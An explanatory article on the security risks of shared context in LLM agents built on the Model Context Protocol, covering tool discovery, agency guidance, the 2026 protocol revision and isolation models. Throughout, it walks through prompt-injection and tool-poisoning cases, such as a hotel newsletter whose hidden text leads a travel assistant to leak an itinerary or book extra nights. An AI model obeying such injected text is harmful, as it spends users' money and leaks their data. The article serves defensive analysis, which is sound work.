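# Security risks of shared context in LLM agents

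## What an agent's context contains and who writes it

An LLM agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads some text and answers with a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a mailbox. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the task is done. The model's context is all the text it reads to produce its next step. It usually includes text from the developer who built the agent, the user, the makers of the tools, and whoever wrote the emails, web pages and documents that the tools fetch. A context is shared when it holds text from sources, tasks or users that do not all deserve the same trust.

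Sharing context creates three security risks. The model may obey text it should only have read. Information from one task or user may appear in another. And a tool added while the agent is running may affect how the agent uses other tools, even unrelated ones.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), calls the protocol the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

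### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview for developers describes three kinds of component in MCP. The host is the application the user opens, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It runs the model, assembles the context and carries out tool calls. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's machine or on a company's remote computers. A client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to four servers has four clients.

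A hypothetical travel assistant has four servers: a calendar and a mailbox from the user's office-software provider, web search from a search company, and flight booking from a travel agency. (The NSA uses a similar assistant to explain MCP.) The user asks the assistant to book a flight to a June conference in Lisbon for under 400 euros.

Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, these servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and enforces the security boundaries. So the travel agency's server gets no copy of the user's email, and normally receives only what the model writes into the inputs of a booking call. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on the premise that a tool has no direct access to the context, so anything it gets from there must arrive in its inputs. The paper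 adds an exception for stored data. If a tool inherits the agent's access to the file system, its code can open the files where the agent keeps its memory.

These principles govern what passes between programs, but not what happens to the servers' text after the host has collected it. The overview leaves that outside the protocol's scope, so each application decides how to manage its context.

### The loop, step by step

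1. The host connects to the four servers and sends each one a `tools/list` request. Each server replies with a list of its tools, giving for every tool a name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. The host merges the four lists into one registry.
2. The user types the request. The host puts together its own standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool definitions, any earlier conversation and the new request, and sends all of it to the model.
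3. The model answers with a structured request to search the calendar for "Lisbon" in June. It runs nothing itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits the request, and other software performs the operation.
4. The host checks the call against its permission rules and may ask the user to approve it. Then the calendar client passes the call to the calendar server, which returns the matching entries.
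5. The host adds the call and its result to the context and sends the whole text to the model again.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model produces a reply with no tool call in it. The host shows that reply to the user.

For the Lisbon trip, the loop might run five times. The model reads the calendar, searches the mailbox for the conference registration to confirm the dates, compares fares on the web, calls the booking tool, and writes a short confirmation. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building such agents, the context does not reset between these turns. The system prompt, tool definitions, conversation, tool inputs and tool outputs all accumulate. When the model fills in the booking call, its context still includes every email and web page it read in earlier turns, even the irrelevant ones.

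Some hosts limit this accumulation through programmatic tool calling. The model writes a short script that calls several tools inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code), and only the script's final output enters the context. For example, a script could compare two hundred fares and return the cheapest. The Model Context Protocol guidance for client developers recommends the method mainly to save space in the context, and it warns that one server's results are still untrusted input to another, even if the model never reads them.

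### Who wrote each piece

By the time the assistant books the flight, its context contains at least the following. The last column describes a typical host, because MCP leaves the display to each application.

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Who can change it | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The host's developer | The developer, with any update | Usually not |
| Tool descriptions | The author of each server | Each server's operator, at any time | Tool names often, full text seldom |
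| The request | The user | The user | Yes |
| Earlier replies and tool calls | The model | The host, when it condenses a long conversation | Replies yes, calls if the host displays them |
| Calendar entries | The user, colleagues, anyone whose invitation reached the calendar | The same people | In the calendar |
| Emails | Anyone who has the address | Any sender, by sending another | In the mailbox, if the user opens them |
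| Web search results | Site owners, and commenters on some sites | The same people | Seldom |
| Booking results | The travel agency, and the airlines whose text it passes on | The same companies | As a summary in the reply |
| Saved preferences | The model or the user, during earlier tasks | The model, the user, any tool that can write to the memory | Only if the user looks |

The user wrote the whole of one row, the request, and may have contributed to two others, the calendar entries and the saved preferences. Strangers can write to at least three rows without breaking into anything. They can add to the calendar by sending an invitation, to the mailbox by sending an email, and to the web results by publishing a page.

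The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, indicate when the model invokes one, ask the user to confirm operations, and show the user a tool's inputs before the call is sent. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. The specification words these as "should" rather than "must", and hosts differ in how far they follow them. Even if a host follows all of them, the user sees the proposed call but may not see the text that prompted it, such as a sentence in an email thousands of words earlier in the context.

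### Instructions, descriptions and data in one text

A person reading the table can tell an employer's instruction from a stranger's email by where it appears, but the model has much less information to distinguish them. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template that the company's interface uses to build a prompt when a developer supplies tools. The template is one continuous text containing, in order, a sentence telling the model that it has tools, formatting rules, the tool definitions, the developer's system prompt and some configuration. In the travel assistant, the travel agency's description of its booking tool would therefore appear above the developer's rules in the same prompt.

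In one provider's format, the host sends tool results to the model in a message with the role "user", which is also the role for the person's own words. The results sit in a block with its own type, `tool_result`, and developers can train a model to give less weight to text in such blocks. But the label is itself part of the model's input, and no code outside the model stops a sentence in a result block from changing what the model does next. Other providers arrange and label the parts differently, but they also give the model a single sequence of text.

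A developer also couldn't solve the problem by telling the model to ignore everything except the system prompt and the user. A good tool description is a set of instructions from a third party, and it works only if it steers the model. Anthropic tells developers that detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, and that a description should cover when to use the tool and when not to.

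Ordinary data also influences the model. The NSA describes an AI travel agent that receives a new request while its history contains an old email about vacation plans. One agent may link the two, while another may treat the request as unrelated. The email can change how an agent interprets the request even though nobody planted anything in it. The NSA is concerned that an attacker could supply such history on purpose.

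### How a server changes its list of tools

The list of tools that the host collects in step 1 can change while the agent is working, because the specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time. An update can add, remove or alter tools. Learning at run time which tools exist, instead of relying on a list fixed in advance, is called dynamic tool discovery.

A server that can announce changes declares a capability called `listChanged`. To receive the announcements, the client must open a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request that includes tool-list changes. When the list changes, the server sends a `notifications/tools/list_changed` message over the stream. The client typically responds with a new `tools/list` request, the host updates its registry, and the model receives the new definitions during the current conversation.

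Suppose the travel agency rewrites the description of its booking tool just after the assistant has read the user's mail. At the next step, the model reads the new description alongside those emails. Nothing in this sequence shows the user the new description. Some hosts may add a step that does, but the NSA found that servers that a user already trusts can often change their capabilities or data access without new approval, and that users often do not learn of the change.

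Delivery is also unreliable. The overview calls notifications "best effort" and advises clients to keep polling for changes. In its worked example, a client may reuse a stored list for five minutes. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now houses MCP, notes that not every client handles the notifications correctly. In a thread titled *MCP* on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a poster described a server that offers only a login tool until the user logs in, then adds the rest. The poster said that if the host ignores the notifications, the server appears to have only one tool until the user restarts the session. The current specification lets a server vary its list this way only according to the credentials sent with each request, so two clients with the same credentials should get the same list.

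Besides its description, a tool can carry annotations, which are machine-readable hints about its behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four true-or-false annotations: whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with the outside world. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without annotations is treated as one that may write and may destroy. However, the server's author fills in the hints, and a client must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server. The author could mark a booking tool that charges a credit card as read-only. That would matter because Anthropic's Agent SDK uses the read-only hint to decide which tools may run at the same time.

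A tool's name also doesn't reliably identify the server it comes from, because it has to be unique only within that server. The mailbox and the search company may both offer a tool called `search`. The specification advises hosts to add a prefix that identifies the server, but cautions that the name a server gives itself may not be unique either.

### Registries and tool search

A registry is a public catalogue where people can find servers. The official Model Context Protocol Registry stores metadata (a server's name, where to get it and how to run it), while the code is kept in general software repositories such as npm and PyPI. To publish under a name, a developer must prove control of the matching web domain or account on GitHub, the code-hosting site. This check establishes who published a hotel-price server, but not what the server does. The registry leaves security scanning to the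 code repositories and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. It is meant for use by those marketplaces, not directly by hosts.

Under the Model Context Protocol registry's moderation policy, moderators remove malware, spam and illegal content but leave up servers with security vulnerabilities, and users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

Tool search works inside the host and reduces the room that tool definitions take up in the context. The guidance for client developers compares a host that uses about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) to load every definition at the start with one that uses about 2,000 by loading only what the task requires. With tool search, the host still collects every definition, but it holds them back and gives the model a search tool. The model describes what it needs and gets matching names with brief descriptions. It then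 fetches the full definition of the tool it wants and calls that tool.

Anthropic's implementation, which is on by default, searches a catalogue of up to 10,000 tools and loads up to five of the best matches, which stay available in later turns. The company gives accuracy as a second reason for the design, because models choose less well when more than 30 to 50 tools are loaded. The same guidance for client developers extends the idea to whole servers, so a host can keep a list of available servers and connect to one mid-task when the model decides it is needed.

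This has mixed effects on security. The context holds fewer third-party descriptions at any moment, which is safer than loading hundreds. But the search matches queries against names and descriptions that server authors wrote, and Anthropic advises authors to include specific keywords so that their tools match more requests. A malicious author can use keywords the same way to get a tool selected more often. Descriptions can also enter the context partway through a task. If the travel assistant looks for a hotel tool after reading the user's mail, the text of that mail can influence the query, and therefore which third-party description the model reads next.

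### Context for one task and context that persists

Jia and colleagues divide an agent's context into two kinds. Task-specific context belongs to the current session and consists of the user's prompt, the conversation so far, and the record of the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Cross-task context persists from one task to the next and includes a memory of preferences and summaries, documents from a knowledge base, and the list of installed tools with their descriptions. The agent keeps this material in files or databases and loads it into the context as needed.

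For the Lisbon trip, the fares and the registration email are task-specific. The user's preference for aisle seats, which the assistant saved after a trip to Oslo, is cross-task. The travel agency's description of its booking tool is also cross-task, because it can enter the context again when the user asks for something unrelated to flights.

In running software, these categories overlap. A session can outlast a task: when a user resumes one in Anthropic's Agent SDK, the full earlier context returns, including files the agent read and actions it took. If someone reopens the Lisbon conversation to plan a family holiday, the conference emails are still in the context. As the context nears its size limit, the SDK replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the user said at the start never to book overnight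 flights, that rule might disappear while a summary of some web page remains. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that the host inserts into every request. That file is also persistent state, which means anything an agent keeps from one task to the next.

An MCP server can keep state between calls, such as a half-finished booking. MCP has had no protocol-level sessions since its July 2026 revision, so the server returns an identifier for that state, which the model passes back in later calls. The specification calls for servers that can identify the caller to check the caller's authority every time. If a server has no such check, anyone who has the identifier can use it, and the identifier appears in the context as ordinary text.

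### Four terms from computer security

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, so something should check them there. The travel assistant has an obvious one between the mailbox, which anyone can write to, and the booking tool, which spends the user's money. Each server is a separate program with its own connection, so a host can inspect what crosses those connections. But the step from "an email mentions a hotel" to "book that hotel" happens inside the model, where the host can't see it by inspecting the connections.

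Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. A hotel's newsletter might contain a request, hidden from human readers, for AI assistants to send the guest's full itinerary. If an assistant searches the mailbox for "Lisbon", reads the newsletter and sends the itinerary, the injection has worked. Researchers call it tool poisoning when the text is in a tool description instead of an email.

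Least privilege means giving each component only the access its job requires. An assistant that books flights needs to read the calendar and search the mailbox, but it doesn't need to send mail, and without that ability it could not have answered the newsletter by email. To enforce this in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a developer has to block unneeded tools separately, because putting a tool on the "allowed" list only exempts it from the approval prompt and leaves the other tools available. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Parasites in the Toolchain* that MCP itself has no fine-grained way to limit what a tool call may do, and they count this among the root causes of the attacks they study.

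A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The newsletter's sender cannot charge the user's credit card, but the assistant can, because the user connected it to the booking server for that purpose. If the newsletter's text leads the model to add two nights at the sender's hotel, the booking server receives a well-formed call with valid credentials and nothing to show that the newsletter prompted it. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to the model in this position, while the security guidance from Model Context Protocol (2025) uses it more narrowly, for attacks on proxy servers, which pass requests on to other services. Every program outside the model has worked correctly, so the charge will go through unless the user notices the extra nights in the confirmation prompt.

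## What the security agencies say

In spring 2026, government security agencies published two documents on dangers like the one in the hotel example, where an agent follows instructions in a stranger's text and spends its user's money. One is the NSA's paper on MCP, dated May 2026. The other, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, appeared at the start of that month and covers agents using any protocol. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Because the NSA worked on both documents, they are not independent sources for the points on which they agree.

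### The NSA's three risks

The NSA names three risks in MCP systems that, in its view, established cyber defences do not adequately address.

Dynamic tool invocation means that an agent can call new tools at run time on its own. If the travel agency's server adds a hotel tool while the assistant is booking the Lisbon flight, the model may call that tool, even though a security review before deployment could not have covered it.

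Implicit trust means one agent assumes another's output is valid without checking it. Suppose a company's expenses agent accepts the travel assistant's confirmation as proof that a flight cost 380 euros. If the assistant got the price wrong, or took it from a planted email, the wrong figure goes into the accounts.

According to the NSA, context sharing becomes a risk when long-lived or overlapping contexts "can leak, blend, or misalign across tasks". The NSA does not define the three verbs, but each plausibly describes a failure that could occur in the travel assistant without an attacker. Context leaks if a detail from a medical email turns up in the notes of a hotel booking. It blends if the assistant combines the Lisbon hotel with the dates of the Oslo trip. It misaligns if the assistant applies the family's holiday budget to a business trip.

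The NSA wants changes throughout the life of a system, from protocol design to the monitoring of running agents. It argues that these risks cannot be fixed one at a time by patching an interface.

### Missing isolation and changes after approval

According to the NSA, developers may reuse the same model interface and message structure for different tasks, but MCP servers often don't isolate tasks or their data from each other, and MCP itself provides no way to isolate these services. The agency gives the example of a server that reports the weather for a location, which a developer might deploy without restrictions because weather data is harmless. If someone later used it to process sensitive information about people or assets at that location, the server would protect that information no better than weather data.

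Weak access control makes isolation harder because a server that can't distinguish between users can't reliably separate their data. MCP does not define how to tie a session to an identity, and many implementations have no authentication. Those that have it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete.

The NSA's complaint that trusted servers can change without new approval also covers changes made without malicious intent. A server's operator may make small improvements in the background, and a service that was harmless when approved could gain access to sensitive resources without review. The NSA quotes the specification's statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

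### The NSA's advice

The NSA tells organisations to place agents, plugins, models and users in separate trust zones, each with its own controls. It suggests matching the zones to the sensitivity of the data, with tools for public information such as weather in one group and access to tools for health or financial records controlled separately. For private data, it prefers a server the organisation runs itself.

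The travel assistant's Lisbon task needs web search, which belongs in a public zone, and the mailbox and booking tool, which belong in a private one. If the host puts all their results into one context, the zones still separate the programs but not the text. The NSA says that a privileged model should not blindly accept data from a user-facing plugin, and leaves it to the developer to decide what the model should do instead.

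The NSA advises caution with dynamic tool discovery unless the organisation verifies a tool's origin or checks its authorisation. Verifying the origin, like the name check in the official registry, establishes who published a tool but not whether its description is harmful.

Signing messages has a similar limit. MCP relies on encryption of the connection, but the protocol cannot enforce that encryption or detect that someone has altered a message. The NSA therefore suggests adding cryptographic signatures, expiry times and replay protection to the messages themselves. These would stop an attacker from changing the price in a booking call on its way to the server, or from resending the call the next day to buy a second ticket. They would not stop the hotel newsletter with the hidden request, because it would reach the model inside a search result that the mailbox server had properly signed.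 A signature shows who sent a message and that it arrived unchanged, but does not check what the text asks for.

The NSA's advice on outputs is the most relevant to shared context, because it concerns text that is about to enter the context. The agency advises organisations to treat every output of a tool or model as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a component they have vetted. It recommends logging and inspecting outputs, limiting their length, and scanning them for forbidden keywords and hidden instructions. But it describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and its conclusion lists "fragile filtering capabilities" among the open concerns. A keyword scan, for instance, misses an instruction that contains none of the listed words.

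Some of the advice would help even after the model has followed an injected instruction. The NSA recommends running each tool in a sandbox, denying servers unneeded file and network access, and sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only specified destinations. If an injection in the newsletter causes the assistant to send an itinerary to an unknown web address, the proxy can block the connection without detecting the injection.

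### A compromised tool in a procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate excessive privileges with an invented company that uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors.

1. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It evaluates these permissions only once, at deployment.
2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions.
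3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges.
4. With carefully crafted requests, the attacker has the agent modify contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off.
5. The logs record these actions under the agent's trusted identity, so they look legitimate and the company is slow to notice.

The agencies call this a confused deputy. They do not explain how the attacker gets from the tool to the agent's privileges, and there are at least two possibilities. If the tool runs with the agent's own credentials, whoever controls the tool can use them directly. If the tool is a separate MCP server without those credentials, the attacker has to put an instruction in the result the tool returns. The result enters the agent's context, and the model makes the payment call itself. Giving each tool its own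 limited credentials would prevent the first attack but not the second, because in the second the agent uses its own credentials.

The scenario also shows why "low-risk" is a doubtful label for a tool in a shared context. The company presumably rated the tool by what it could do alone, but once its output was in the same context as the payment tool's description, an attacker could use it to reach the payment tool. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, when users combine tools from several servers, the risk profile is "a property of the session, not of any single server".

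Several of the agencies' recommendations would interrupt this attack. Narrower permissions in step 1 would limit what the attacker inherits. Checking authorisation for every privileged request, instead of once at deployment, would help only if the rules distinguished normal payments from abnormal ones. The strongest protection against step 4 is human approval for high-impact actions. The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

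Another of the agencies' hypothetical cases shows how damage can spread between agents. A company connects a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permissions it stored at start-up, so the attacker can use account-management functions. Weak separation between agents then lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

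### Advice on third-party tools and isolation

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to verify that every outside component comes from a trusted source and to keep a registry of trusted components. They also want agents limited to an approved list of tools and versions, which the organisation regularly checks. They warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to that of a legitimate one. They recommend that tool descriptions follow a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

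An approved list of versions works well for software that an organisation downloads and runs itself, since the code stays the same until someone updates it. It works less well for a remote MCP server. The travel agency can rewrite its tool description on its own computers without announcing a new version, so the organisation would have to compare the current description with the one it approved.

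For isolation, the agencies advise separating agents with different functions, putting high-risk agents in separate domains, and applying strict controls when one agent hands work to another. They suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" (an agent that carries out actions). In the travel assistant example, one agent would read the mailbox and another would have access to the booking tool. The booking agent would never see the newsletter, only what the reading agent passed on. The hidden request would be unlikely to reach the booking agent if the reading agent passed on only two dates and a city, but it might get through in a free-form summary.

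For a single agent, the agencies recommend a clear hierarchy of instructions in the context and say the model should take each source's trustworthiness into account. Both measures rely on the model to make these distinctions correctly, whereas using separate agents keeps some of the text out of its context.

The agencies' most general recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. An assistant that can search a whole mailbox and charge a credit card would be hard to fit within those limits.

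### What supports the claims

The NSA cites 25 works. Eight are the MCP project's pages. Nine are posts or code from companies, including Microsoft and the security firms Invariant Labs and Oligo Security. Four are research papers, including *Mind Your Server* by Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of *Parasites in the Toolchain*. The other four are a news article, a guide to web security risks, an industry group's threat analysis, and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NSA helped write.

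The table traces the claims that matter most for shared context, along with one software flaw for comparison. A demonstration shows that something can happen, a measurement shows how often it happens or how widespread it is, and a judgement is the agency's own assessment.

| The NSA's claim | Source it cites | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| MCP systems face the three risks described above | None for the list itself | Judgement |
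| Servers often lack isolation between tasks or data | None | Judgement |
| A trusted server can often change without new approval | None at that point, but the WhatsApp case includes such a change | Judgement, with one demonstration |
| One server's tool description can make an agent expose another server's data | Invariant Labs, on WhatsApp | Demonstration |
| Broad permissions let tools copy private GitHub content into public places | Invariant Labs, on GitHub | Demonstration |
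| Poisoned text that passes between agents is a "systemic" threat | A research paper, Invariant Labs and Microsoft | Judgement about scale, without a figure |
| A flaw in a tool for testing servers let attackers run code | Oligo Security | Demonstration of a flaw, since fixed |
| Attackers can exploit tools with the same name | Zhao and colleagues | Measurement of a different problem |

The NSA writes that research "demonstrates" that MCP clients often can't specify unique tool identifiers, so a malicious server's tool can override a legitimate one. The last citation, to Zhao and colleagues, does not support this claim, because they never discuss such collisions. They study attackers who plant text in outside sources such as forum posts, and they assume that the attacker has not compromised any server. The closest they come is a sentence on earlier work by other researchers, who manipulated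 tool names and descriptions to make models prefer a malicious server. That work concerns how a model chooses between different tools, not how the software or the model confuses two tools that share a name.

Name confusion is a plausible risk because the MCP specification does not guarantee unique tool names. The NSA could have cited the specification instead. The agency also writes that name confusion has "allowed malicious actors" to load their own code, but gives no other source for this claim, so the paper does not establish that such an attack has happened.

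The NSA gives no figures, even though "often" is a claim about frequency. It says that the paper draws on patterns from real deployments, but not how many it examined or how. It also describes its cases as risks that people have "identified and/or exploited in the real world", which covers both researchers' staged attacks and crimes. In the executive summary, the NSA cites deliberately vulnerable servers, which security researchers released as illustrations, as proof that the risks are concrete. Such servers show how an attack works, but not how many ordinary servers would be vulnerable to it.

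The six agencies' document has a list of further reading but no numbered references, and its scenarios are illustrations. Neither document reports a test of its own recommendations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible".

Agencies like these may know of incidents they can't publish, and their warnings deserve weight as expert opinion. But readers can't check that knowledge, and the two documents do not establish how common these failures are or how well the recommended controls work.

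### Who coordinates the tools

The NSA's diagram of MCP shows one server with three tools. The server "acts as the orchestrator" and passes each of the model's requests to the right tool. Zhao and colleagues assign that role to the host, which coordinates several clients, each connected to its own server. Their description matches the protocol's design.

This affects where an organisation puts its checks. A check on combinations of requests belongs in the host, although someone who followed the NSA's diagram might put every check in the server, expecting all requests to pass through it. In the travel assistant, the mailbox server receives only a search for "Lisbon", and the booking server receives only a request that includes two extra hotel nights. Each request is valid by itself, but the host can detect that the second came after the newsletter entered the context. Servers still need their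 own checks, such as whether the caller may make a booking and whether the inputs have the right form. These checks give no protection when the server's operator is the attacker, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

An organisation can build something closer to the NSA's picture with a gateway, a program that sits between the host and all its servers. The gateway receives every server's calls and results. It normally has no access to the user's original request or the tools built into the host, so it may be unable to determine whether the user wanted those extra nights.

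The NSA shows the same confusion when it warns that clients share information freely with multiple servers. Each MCP client connects to only one server, and information passes between servers through the model's context. Securing each connection separately would leave this path open.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The NSA based its criticism on the November 2025 specification. On 28 July 2026 the MCP project released a new one, which Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the largest revision since launch. Its main change is to make the protocol stateless, so each request contains what a server needs to process it instead of relying on a remembered connection.

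Under the November version, a client began with a handshake to establish which version and features it and the server supported. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the handshake was mandatory but session identifiers and stored information about each client were optional. Where a company ran several copies of a server, a session tied the client to one copy or required the copies to share a store of sessions. The revision removes the handshake and the session, so any copy can answer any request.

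Removing protocol sessions answers part of the NSA's criticism of them. The agency warned that someone who hijacked a session could impersonate the client and inject malicious prompts. An attacker can still steal an access token, the credential that lets a client use a server. The revision also tightens login by requiring clients to check which authorisation server sent a response, when the response identifies it, and forbidding them to reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another. These rules protect against confusion between authorisation servers, but don't limit what an agent may do with a tool after it has logged in.

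The NSA also complained that MCP reverses the usual relationship by letting servers make requests of clients. Under the revision, a server may do so only while it is processing a request from the client, which earlier versions recommended but did not require. If the travel agency's tool needs confirmation of a price, it returns a result indicating that it needs input. The client asks the user, then sends the original call again with the answer attached. Every such question therefore results from something the user or the agent started.

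The project has also deprecated sampling, which lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. The deprecation covers a sampling option, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), that lets a server ask the host to include context from all connected servers. Deprecated features continue to work for at least a year, but new software should not adopt them.

The NSA found that audit logs were minimal or missing in many implementations. The revision documents a common format for tracing calls. Once developers set up the tracing, an investigator can follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next.

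Two smaller changes concern data from different users. The project removed the request that listed a server's long-running jobs, because without sessions a server could not safely limit the list to the right client. Servers must also label lists and documents as public or private, which determines whether shared caches (stores of recent answers) may keep a copy. If a developer wrongly labels one user's documents as public, a cache could serve them to another user, so the Agentic AI Foundation reminds developers to mark per-user data.

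The NSA's points about message signing, new approval when a tool changes, and separation of different servers' text in the model's context still apply, because *Key Changes* lists none of these measures. Tool lists now have an expiry time, so a client knows when to fetch a new one, but a fresh list can still contain a description that the user never approved.

The revision also shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and operators, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. Akamai, which sells security services, similarly concluded that some protocol-level risks shrink or disappear and that overall security now depends on how each application implements the protocol. Older software will also remain in use for some time. On the day of the release, Anthropic said in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*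 (2026) that it was still rolling out support across its products.

### Why the context stays full

"Stateless" describes the exchange between client and server. When the travel assistant calls the booking tool, any of the travel agency's computers can now handle the request without a record of an earlier connection. But the revision does not shorten the model's context, which is in the host. The host still sends the model the whole conversation before each step.

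The revision can even add to the context, because servers now return identifiers for stored state, called handles, that pass through the model. Under the old design, a session identifier could point to that state from a part of the message that the model never read. The Model Context Protocol project considers the change an improvement, because the model can reason about handles and carry them from one tool to another.

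Text in the context can influence how the model uses handles. The handle for a half-finished flight booking might be in the same context as a hotel newsletter containing instructions to send the handle to another server or complete the wrong booking. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to give handles an expiry time and to check who owns them. An ownership check would stop a stranger who obtained the handle, but the user's own assistant is entitled to use it and could still complete the wrong booking.

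## Analyses of why a single context has no internal boundary

The security agencies advise organisations to put tools in separate zones, but the text from those tools still ends up in one context. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have tried to work out how this affects security, mostly using ideas from older areas of computer science. Their arguments are about design, so they show which influences a shared context allows but not how often those influences do harm.

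### The comparison with operating systems

An operating system gives every running program, or process, its own region of memory. Suppose a script runs one program that counts the accounts in a protected password file, then another that emails the count to an administrator. The second program receives the count through an explicit channel, such as a pipe, and cannot read the passwords.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user. The software that runs the model (the host, in MCP's terms) corresponds to the kernel, the core program that controls what every other program may do. Tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel, and the context corresponds to memory.

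The researchers examined four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. OpenClaw is a full-featured assistant, IronClaw prioritizes security, Nanobot keeps its code small, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. The researchers looked for nine operating-system protections, and process isolation was the only one that all four agents lacked entirely. Tools called one after another leave their intermediate results in a shared context, where each result can influence how the model calls the next tool. NemoClaw's sandbox surrounds the whole agent, so it doesn't prevent this.

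This finding comes from the agents' design. To test isolation, Pirch and colleagues mostly attacked stored data, such as another user's session records, which they could extract from all four agents. They did not study coding agents such as Claude Code, whose makers control the tools and permissions more tightly.

The analogy is loose where it equates the context with memory. Tools often run as separate processes, and a tool normally sees only the inputs that the model writes for it, but the same model reads all the tools' results. In the password script, the software that connects the two programs never has to interpret the data passing between them, whereas a model usually has to read one tool's result to decide what to do next. Pirch and colleagues still think an equivalent of process isolation is feasible. Under this approach, which none of the four agents uses, each tool call would get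 a small context holding only the data it requires, with explicit channels for input and output.

The analogy fails more seriously over the difference between data and instructions. A processor can mark a region of memory as data, which prevents anything stored there from running as code. This protection, called Data Execution Prevention, stops many attacks that smuggle code in as data. A context has no equivalent marking that is enforced on the model. The researchers regard prompt injection defences as attempts to build such a protection for language models, but do not consider them a robust boundary.

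### How security labels combine

Information-flow control gives a more exact account of what happens inside the context. It labels data, carries the labels along as programs process the data, and blocks actions that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents, using a confidentiality label to mark data as secret or public and an integrity label to mark it as trusted or untrusted. A step's output is secret if any of its inputs is secret, and untrusted if any of them is untrusted.

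Suppose the travel assistant reads a private file with the user's passport details, then a public web page about entry rules, and writes a note saying that the passport is valid for the trip. The host must keep the note as secret as the file, because the note may reveal the expiry date. It must also trust the note no more than the page, because whoever wrote the page may have got the rules wrong or lied about them.

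Labels can also list the people who may read a document and those who could have written to it. Combining documents narrows the set of permitted readers and widens the set of possible authors. If A, B and C may read and could have written to one document, and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both, but any of the four could have contributed to it.

Data keeps its label after further processing. *SPA* (2026) points out that a summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted. Otherwise an attacker could remove the label from an instruction by having a model rephrase it.

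In an ordinary program, an analyst can often trace which inputs a line of code uses. A host cannot reliably do this for a language model, so the cautious assumption is that every output depends on the entire context.

| Step | Text that enters the context | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request to check the passport | Public, trusted |
| 2 | The passport file | Secret, trusted |
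| 3 | The web page on entry rules | Secret, untrusted |
| 4 | The model's note | Secret, untrusted |
| 5 | A request to find a restaurant in Lisbon | Secret, untrusted |
| 6 | A request to book the flight | Secret, untrusted |

Costa and colleagues describe two rules that a host could enforce with these labels. The host may send data only to recipients allowed to read it, and may carry out a consequential action only if the action has a trusted label. At step 5, the first rule blocks the restaurant search, because the query would go to an outside company and the model wrote it after reading the passport file. At step 6, the second rule blocks the booking, because the web page might have prompted it. The words "restaurants in Lisbon" reveal nothing about the passport, but the host can't infer from the labels that the query is harmless.

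*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the same effect with a running label that summarises all the data a computation has read. After one download from an untrusted site, the software blocks writes to a destination that requires the user's level of trust. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent's context label can quickly become too restrictive. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

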